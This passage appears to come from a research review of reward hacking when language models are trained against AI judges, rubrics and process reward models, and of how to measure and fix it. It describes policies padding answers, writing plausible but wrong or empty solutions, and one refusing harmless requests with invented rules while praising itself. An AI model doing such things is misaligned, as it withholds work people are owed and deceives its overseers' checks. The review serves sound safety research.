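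A worked example shows why the score alone cannot reveal this. Suppose a policy writes 64 answers to one question and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one. Leave out noise, and assume that quality and bias are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Then

rise in score = 2.34 × standard deviation of the score

change in quality = 2.34 × covariance of quality and score ÷ standard deviation of the score

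The covariance of quality and score equals the variance of quality plus the covariance of quality and bias.

If quality and bias are independent and each has a variance of 1, the score, which is their sum, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Selection raises the score by 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.3 and quality by 2.34 × 1 ÷ 1.41 = 1.7, so half of the apparent improvement is bias.

Now suppose that bias has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality, so that the answers the judge overrates tend to be worse. The variance of the score is still 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so the score again rises by 3.3. But the covariance of quality and score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so quality changes by 2.34 × (−0.5) ÷ 1.41 = −0.8. A developer who watched only the score could not tell the two cases apart.

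A test on fixed answers could distinguish independent bias from opposed bias if it compared answers to the same question. In that comparison, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 with independent bias and −0.35 with opposed bias. Pooling the questions can hide this difference. If average quality also varies between questions, with a variance of 4, and the judge tracks that variation perfectly, the correlation with opposed bias rises to 0.64.

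Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this with GPT-5 as the judge. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

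Joint normality also rules out an important danger, that quality rises at first and then falls as selection gets stronger. It makes average quality a straight-line function of the score, so quality either keeps rising under selection or falls from the start. Real judges can have rare weaknesses that matter only once the search is wide enough. Suppose that one answer in 100 contains a trick that earns a score of 10 from the judge with independent bias, although the answer's quality is −3. The table gives the averages for the selected answer.

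| Answers sampled | Score, independent or opposed bias | Quality, independent bias | Quality, opposed bias | Score, rare trick | Quality, rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 6.5 | −0.6 |

With the rare trick, selection appears to help with up to 16 answers but does harm with 64, where there is a 47% chance that at least one answer contains the trick. A fixed test set of 100 answers would have a 37% chance of containing no examples of the trick.

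When the tester selects on a single score, noise acts like independent bias because the winner is chosen partly for a lucky score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same weakness in robotics, where best-of-N selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as N grew.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully for language models. They studied reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised policies against the proxies and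 tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

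They discuss four ways for a measure to fail, which come from an earlier classification:

- **Regressional:** selection partly favours noise, as in the example with independent bias.
- **Extremal:** the measure stops tracking quality for unusual outputs, as with the rare trick.
- **Causal:** a feature goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. For instance, informative answers may be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
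- **Adversarial:** the policy deliberately manipulates the measure.

Gao and colleagues thought that extremal failures caused most of the fall in the gold score. They considered their models too weak to produce adversarial failures, and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable models.

Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and selected from up to 8,192 answers. They modelled optimisation as a choice among independent normal draws, much like the worked example. The highest gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly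 with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in its training data. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. A judge that works from a prompt and a rubric has no such training set, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

### Reading the two curves

The basic measure is the score-quality gap:

gap = average score from the judge − average score from the reference

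The judge's score and the reference score must cover the same answers and use the same scale. If the reference is an answer key, the gap between the two scores is the judge's pass rate minus the policy's accuracy.

The gap can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the judge marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and the reference marks 60. The reference rejects 25 of the judge's 80 and accepts 5 that the judge rejected, so the gap is 25 − 5 = 20 points. The tester should also report the share of criteria that only the judge marks as met, here 25%, which Yang and colleagues call the overclaim fraction.

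With an answer key, the tester should track the rate at which wrong answers pass. Zhou shows how this rate determines the gap:

gap = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers passed − share that are right × share of right answers rejected

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge rejects 10% of those and passes 30% of the wrong ones. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 points. If optimisation raises the pass rate for wrong answers to 80%, the gap grows to 26 points. But on easy questions, where 95% of the answers are right, the gap would be about −6 points even with that 80% pass rate, and the judge would look too strict. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the test needs questions that the policy often gets wrong.

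In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) take only the criteria that the judge has newly marked as met since the last check and calculate the share that every member of a reference panel rejects. This focuses the measure on what the training is currently teaching. The share won't start at zero, because some verdicts change by chance, so the tester should look at whether it rises. Running the unchanged policy twice would show how much of the share is due to chance.

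A constant gap is weak evidence of a problem. The judge may be lenient or the reference strict, and adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking of answers nor what GRPO learns from them. Diverging curves are better evidence, especially if the reference score falls while the judge's score rises. As Yang and colleagues explain, a fixed bias in either measure can shift its curve but cannot make the two curves move in opposite directions.

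Quality can improve even as the gap widens. In the worked example with independent bias, the gap grows from 0 to 1.7 while quality also rises by 1.7. A flat reference score may mean that the policy has reached the limit of its ability. Training with the answer key as the reward helps to check this, because an improvement there shows that the policy could have done better.

Wang and colleagues date the start of the hacking to the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring outputs that use the planted shortcut pass set thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and report the range of starting steps as well as the most common one. If the shortcut is unknown, someone has to read the outputs from before and after the split to find out what changed.

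### When the reference is wrong too

The main weakness of the test is that the reference measure can be wrong. If it shares the judge's errors, both curves will rise while quality falls. It can also make a real improvement look like hacking. For example, a reference that penalises long answers may give lower scores as a policy learns to give fuller explanations. Diverging curves rule out only those reference errors that stay constant as the policy changes.

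Answer keys avoid much of this because persuasive writing has no effect on them. Zhou uses them for maths and runs hidden tests on computer programs. For problems like the bridge, a program can calculate the best option. But a key doesn't check the reasoning, so it is most useful for detecting when a judge's scores rise but the accuracy of the answers doesn't.

Where there is no key, a panel of models from different companies reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5. Of the two judges used in training, the weaker, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, so for the stronger judge the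 panel is closer to a second opinion than to a clearly better measure. The answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

Panels help less if their members find the same wrong answers convincing. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges independently accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half the wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Zhou observed a similar effect in small models, where the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges, each from a different company, rose from 44% to 65%, although the policy had trained against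 only one of them.

A panel that uses the judge's rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. So Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to set the rubric aside and compare answers from before and after training.

People should also check a sample of the answers, without knowing which stage of training each came from. The sample has to include answers that the judge and the panel both approve, because checking only their disagreements would never reveal a mistake they share. Human reviewers can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Reviewers therefore need enough time and information to check the reasoning.

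For a judge of decisions, a sensible compromise is to mix some problems that have calculated answers into a larger set that doesn't. The panel grades all the responses, and the tester compares its scores with the calculated answers where they exist. If the panel's scores rise on those problems while accuracy stays flat, people need to check its scores on the rest before relying on them.

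## What happened when models were trained against judges of reasoning

In 2026, several groups trained models against judges that scored mathematics, medical and scientific answers, and general chat. The judge's score rose in almost every run, but the quality of the answers did not always improve. Most of the trained models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the studies are better evidence of how judges fail than of how often a leading model would exploit one.

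### Process reward models

Because process reward models score each step of a trace, they can give a policy credit for the good part of a failed solution. The step scores still have to be reduced to one number, and the right method depends on what the scores measure. Some process reward models estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, so the score after the last step can be used for the whole trace. Others are meant to find the first mistake, so the lowest step score is used.

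Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested models of both kinds. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to existing maths problems and solutions. The first four in the table should not change the score, and the last four should lower it. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

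| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap the question for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected either model's scores, but both models caught logical faults unevenly. Qwen's scores fell sharply on average for unfounded assumptions, yet many traces lost almost nothing. The paper's text says Skywork detected swapped questions reliably and Qwen mostly missed them, but the averages suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which model did better on these. Some of the small drops are defensible, because an unnecessary assumption may not affect the calculation, and a solution that answers the wrong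 question can still contain no false steps.

Tiwari and colleagues then used each process reward model as the only reward for a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, and measured accuracy against the answer key. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, therefore applies only to the run with the Qwen reward model.

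The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that looked like serious mathematics but were wrong. The one trained against Qwen wrote only a single harmless opening remark, with no mathematics. A bridge adviser with this second habit would say only that it was going to consider the options carefully.

Using the lowest step score as the reward encourages this kind of emptiness, because each extra step gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag an error and lower the reward. The incentive to avoid writing anything that could be wrong is even stronger for a policy that can rarely solve the problem.

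To measure how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems while trying to preserve the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Rephrasing the ordinary solutions in the fixed set had hardly changed their scores, so the policy had probably learned wording that Skywork overrates and that was rare in that set. But the test on the fixed set used a larger version of Skywork than the training did, which may explain part of the difference.

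Resistance to one kind of pressure also didn't guarantee resistance to another. An automated search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions worked well on the small Skywork model and failed on Qwen, yet Qwen was the model that gave the policy a perfect reward.

The experiment did not include a run in which the answer key supplied the reward. The policy could solve almost none of these problems, and it may have been too weak to learn them from any reward. The results show that a policy can get high scores without correct mathematics, but not that a better judge would have raised its accuracy.

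### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with general chat requests and three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the reference and scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the reference's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

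Most policies trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them. By the end of training, the reference's scores for all these policies had dropped badly. Larger judges generally delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

The results looked much better with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reference's scores rose along with the judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A tester who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the judge was safe to train against.

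The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of the most successful policies, which they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. It refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with invented rules and praised its own answers. The researchers changed the reference's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the reference still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing questions of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, a small model that refused to do the work, above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard questions the policy scored 39%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86%, close to the 87% of OpenAI's o3.

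When models were trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from the reference's written reasoning, the judge's score again rose while the reference's fell. One possible explanation for the difference is that the other judges had learned to reason like the reference, so the same outputs misled both. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 made the same mistake.

Training against judges that reasoned for longer also led to higher scores from the reference. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. But the reference could reward a useless refusal, so its higher scores are weak evidence that longer reasoning by the judges produced better answers.

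### Rubrics: errors by the judge and gaps in the criteria

A rubric score can mislead because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave out something important, and the May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues separates these two problems. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical or science questions against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used the three-model panel as the reference.

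With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in medicine about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

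The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. The bridge examples here are invented.

| Error by the judge | Share of cases | Example with the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the costs of closure and a weight limit, but the trace gives only one |
| Credits something that is only implied or missing | 34.6% | The trace recommends the limit without explaining why, and the judge supplies the reason |
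| Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | The trace discusses costs but never works out an expected cost |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the near-misses that both judges already tended to accept, so it did not need to find an unusual weakness.

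The second problem remained even when the judge applied the criteria well. The panel compared answers from the untrained medical policy and the one trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.1 points higher on completeness, but 0.9 lower on factual correctness, 1.1 lower on relevance and 2.9 lower on conciseness.

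The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell slightly. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a policy can keep gaining points by adding material. The researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so the cause is not certain.

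An outside benchmark can have the same limitation. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 at the last check and was still improving. But about three quarters of HealthBench's rubric weight also rewards answers for including something, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers here too. The scores therefore confirm that the strong judge applied rubrics better, but not that the answers were better overall.

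Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the difference closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the weak-judge runs, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. The difference presumably can't be used to detect what the rubric omits, since it measures progress towards the rubric.

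### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

In the June 2026 rubric study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. The judge was Qwen3.5-27B, with a planted bonus of 0.5 for certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise. In the six settings where the policy learned to exploit the bonus, this took between 68 and 478 steps. The researchers traced the timing to how often the rewarded feature appeared in good answers early in training, before any exploitation:

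odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers ÷ odds of the feature in poor answers

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the rewarded words had a ratio of 1.09, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the policy did not begin exploiting it until step 478. If a feature tends to accompany good work, training on quality makes it more common at first, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but it gives testers reason to suspect that a policy will first find the weaknesses that look most like quality.

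After discovering the bonus, the policy usually exploited it quickly. It exploited the format bias more slowly, probably because the format was difficult to write. The untrained policy produced that format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy?

A judge might fail because it is poor at detecting mistakes, or because the policy has become too capable for it. If the gap in capability between judge and policy matters most, a judge that works today could fail as soon as policies improve.

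In October 2026, Wang tried to separate these explanations using school maths problems. Two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on each solution without reasoning first, and the answer key was the reference. Wang measured how far each judge gave way:

exploited share = (wrong answers accepted now − wrong answers accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − wrong answers accepted at the start)

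All the terms are shares of the policy's wrong answers. An exploited share of 100% means the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. The table covers seven of the 12 combinations. The AUROC figures are for the judge's scores before training.

| Judge | Policy | AUROC | Step at which exploited share reached 30% | Exploited share, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
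| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 65% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 41% | 61% → 61% |

A wider gap between judge and policy did not appear to delay exploitation. The best evidence comes from comparing the 3B judge of the 0.5B policy with the 7B judge of the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge was larger relative to its policy and further ahead of it in skill, yet it reached the 30% mark 2.6 times sooner and ended up with twice the exploited share. A second comparison planned in advance supported the same conclusion.

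Across all 12 combinations, a higher AUROC tended to go with a lower exploited share later on (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between distance and exploited share was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. The judge's ability is therefore the better-supported explanation for how badly these judges failed, although the difference between the two correlations could be chance. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon a judge failed.

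*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a policy stronger than the judge, a case that Wang's experiment hardly covers. A policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class quickly learned to exploit a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge, and an even weaker judge failed sooner. A weaker judge is both less able and more distant from the policy, so either difference could explain this result, which is sometimes taken as evidence that distance matters. Wang's experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because its only judge that was smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems as the policy did.

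Most of the wrong answers in Wang's study contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted this answer. Of 220 such answers examined, 127 first went wrong in the plan for solving the problem and 54 in the arithmetic. For most judges, a tester could not have spotted the problem from the answers' length or appearance.

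### More convincing answers

Wang's study builds on an earlier result by Zhou, who used self-play. One model wrote answers, judged them and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. With Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that its original version accepted.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B rose from 57% to 77%, and by Llama 3.1 8B from 48% to 57%. After training, three judges from different companies all accepted the wrong answer in 255 cases where at least one of them had rejected the earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, all three had rejected it. Wang found that the effect carried over less to other judges. Wrong answers learned by training against the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected a Llama judge,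 and those learned against better Qwen judges misled it only partly. This may be because a poor judge accepts mistakes that any other judge would catch, so training against it doesn't push the policy to make subtler ones.

Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the final gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 percentage points. On factual questions, where accuracy started at 89%, there was no inflation. In both cases the judge had fewer wrong answers to accept, so these results don't show that it had improved.

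Models also exploited the judges in different ways across studies. Policies trained on medical rubrics wrote much longer answers, those trained against the Qwen process reward model wrote almost empty ones, and in Zhou's main experiment the wrong answers that passed became shorter. A tester who monitored only length would have missed several failures.

Quality also changed differently across the experiments. In the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reference score rose before it levelled off, and in the chat experiments, quality peaked higher with larger judges before declining. Stopping training early can preserve gains like these. In the maths experiments by Wang and Zhou, accuracy never clearly improved, so there was no clear gain to preserve.

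### When quality did improve

In the June rubric study's runs without a planted bias, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, and a similar run raised the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 33.3. The policy that learned to exploit the rewarded words still improved, to 44.4 on HealthBench, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. The gains were mostly limited to the kind of task used in training, and scores on a general writing test fell slightly. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its gains could partly reflect the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

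Training with an answer key as the reward gives firmer evidence that learning was possible. When Wang did this, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge raised accuracy by more than 4 points. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points from the key, which could be chance, so the judge may not have caused that policy's lack of progress.

Part of an apparent gain can also come from the policy becoming more consistent, rather than learning to solve new problems. During training, a policy samples several answers with some randomness. With the 7B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers rose by 15 percentage points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its single most likely answers rose by only 3, too little to distinguish from chance. The policy was mostly giving its usual answer more often, which is useful if people will use the model with random sampling.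 The same thing happened early in training when the answer key supplied the reward.

Using a judge to select answers can help without any training. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose among several answers to medical and science questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. On a 100-point scale, the chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were 4 to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. One round of revision guided by the judge also raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

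Zhou tried selection on programming problems, and it barely improved the programs. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The judge was the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that had written the programs, and it had no rubric. Zhang and colleagues used much larger judges and gave them the rubric, which must have helped. But their reference also scored answers by rubric, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to the criteria, whereas Zhou's tests checked whether the programs worked.

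### Does accuracy on a fixed test predict usefulness in training?

When judges differ widely in accuracy, a fixed test broadly predicts which will hold up better in training. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 76% to 83%. GPT-OSS-120B also held up far better in training. However, the fixed test understated the difference. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, but about seven times as many over the course of training.

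Ranking judges by accuracy can give the wrong order when the judges are closer together. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the reference using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Learned from the reference's reasoning | Alpha | Reference's score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasons first | Yes | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
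| 8B, reasons first | Yes | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasons first | No | 0.851 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasons first | No | 0.860 | Stayed low or fell |
| 14B, scores at once | No | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores at once, with rubrics | No | 0.897 | Failed in a similar way |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while one with an alpha of 0.859 appeared to succeed. But that apparent success included the policy that refused harmless requests, so neither the fixed test nor the reference's score identified a judge that improved the answers.

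The September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues shows another reason why accuracy and usefulness can differ. They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four comparisons, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, which gave the policies more differences to learn from, even if some were wrong.

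The advantage was small, averaging about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of the differences could be noise. The judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training did not always conflict. Asking the judge about all the criteria at once usually made it less accurate and tended to produce weaker policies. Having it give the verdict before its explanation usually improved both its accuracy and the policies. When the researchers replaced a 3B judge with GPT-OSS-20B and kept true-or-false verdicts, the trained policy scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, again by about 0.01 on average.

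These comparisons show which judge or format led to better results after training, but they are weak evidence that training helped at all. In the selection experiments, single answers from the untrained 1.5B policy scored 36.5 out of 100 on one set of science questions. After training, the same policy scored between 30 and 35 on that set, although the conditions may have differed.

A tester could look for a better predictor than overall accuracy. Zhou proposes a simple risk score, calculated before any optimisation:

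risk = share of wrong answers that the judge accepts × share of the policy's answers that are wrong

This measure reflects how much reward a model can get for mistakes, and it ranked Zhou's settings roughly correctly by severity. It is a poor guide to how many more mistakes a judge will accept once models are trained against it. Among the self-judging Qwen models, the 8B version was the strictest at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers. After training it accepted 93%, more than the 4B or 14B version.

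Wang screened eight further predictors on eight combinations of judge and policy. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the eventual exploited share, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. Wang then fixed the choice of predictor and tested it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUROC ordered all three correctly. A random ordering would get all three pairs right one time in six, so this result doesn't establish that AUROC is the better measure, but it does show how easily a predictor chosen from a few runs can look better than it is.

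## Changing a judge that fails and testing it again

A developer whose judge fails a test can change the judge itself or change how training uses its scores. Some fixes are simple, such as adding a criterion for missing options to a rubric that lacks one. The weaknesses that policies exploited in the training experiments are harder to remove. Researchers have tried training judges on expert ratings, training them against a model that invents faulty steps, varying the criteria while the policy trains, and giving credit only for claims that a record of actions supports.

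### Training on expert ratings

The conceptual arguments that Cooper and colleagues rated can serve as training data as well as a test. In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used them to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Experts had mostly given ratings without explanations, so there was little written reasoning for the judge to learn from. The researchers therefore had it answer with a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning first. The rating was the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which gives the same result on every run.

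Training moved the judge's probabilities towards the expert's rating. If that rating corresponded to a 4, the target gave the most probability to 4 and less to scores further from it. Training only for the right average would have allowed the judge to put half its probability on 0 and half on 8.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. Each time, the trained judge ranked unseen critiques better than the untrained one, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The table covers the critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

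| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Untrained judge, rated 0.9 or higher | Trained judge, rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have scored the model-written critiques higher because of their fluent, confident style. But how Cooper and colleagues chose those critiques could also explain part of the difference. They had AI judges rate a large number of critiques, then added to the dataset some that the best judges disagreed about and some that those judges rated highly. The dataset therefore probably contains more critiques that models overrate than an ordinary sample would.

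The fall to 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge could achieve it just by lowering all its ratings. The better ranking is stronger evidence, because lowering every rating by the same amount would not change the order.

The researchers reworded the critiques to check whether the trained judge had only learned to recognise a style. It kept its advantage, and both judges gave the reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. So the improvement doesn't depend on exact wording, though the trained judge could still be using a cue that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of points a critique makes.

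Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results. In two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained for longer on one split. The table gives the ranking loss, where lower is better.

| Language | Untrained | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
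| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Longer training clearly helped here, even though the 12-pass judge learned from only 262 critiques instead of 343. But three passes had already improved the Mandarin result on this split, so it was not one of the two cases where the judge had got worse. It is still unknown whether longer training would fix those.

The method needs little data. An expert took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short critique, so rating 343 of them would take roughly 30 to 85 hours. But the judge also learns its raters' taste, here mostly one person's, and may learn to give the right rating for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges trained only for correct verdicts do this, and are less reliable at supplying rewards as a result. It proposes measuring the judge's reasons as well, but a judge that returns a single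 digit gives no reasons to measure.

Nobody has yet reported training a policy against this judge, and its developers expect reward hacking to be a major problem. In one possible test using the dataset, the trained policy could write new critiques of positions that already have rated critiques, and a stronger model could score them after seeing the rubric and the existing ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that this scoring method is fairly accurate. Its scores would still reflect the same expert's taste, so people with a different background should check a sample.

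### Training against a generator of faulty steps

A fixed set of ratings covers only the mistakes that somebody collected. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had a second model produce new mistakes throughout the judge's training. This generator rewrites a correct step from a maths solution, and the judge then decides whether the new step is correct.

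| Rewritten step | Judge's verdict | Generator's reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
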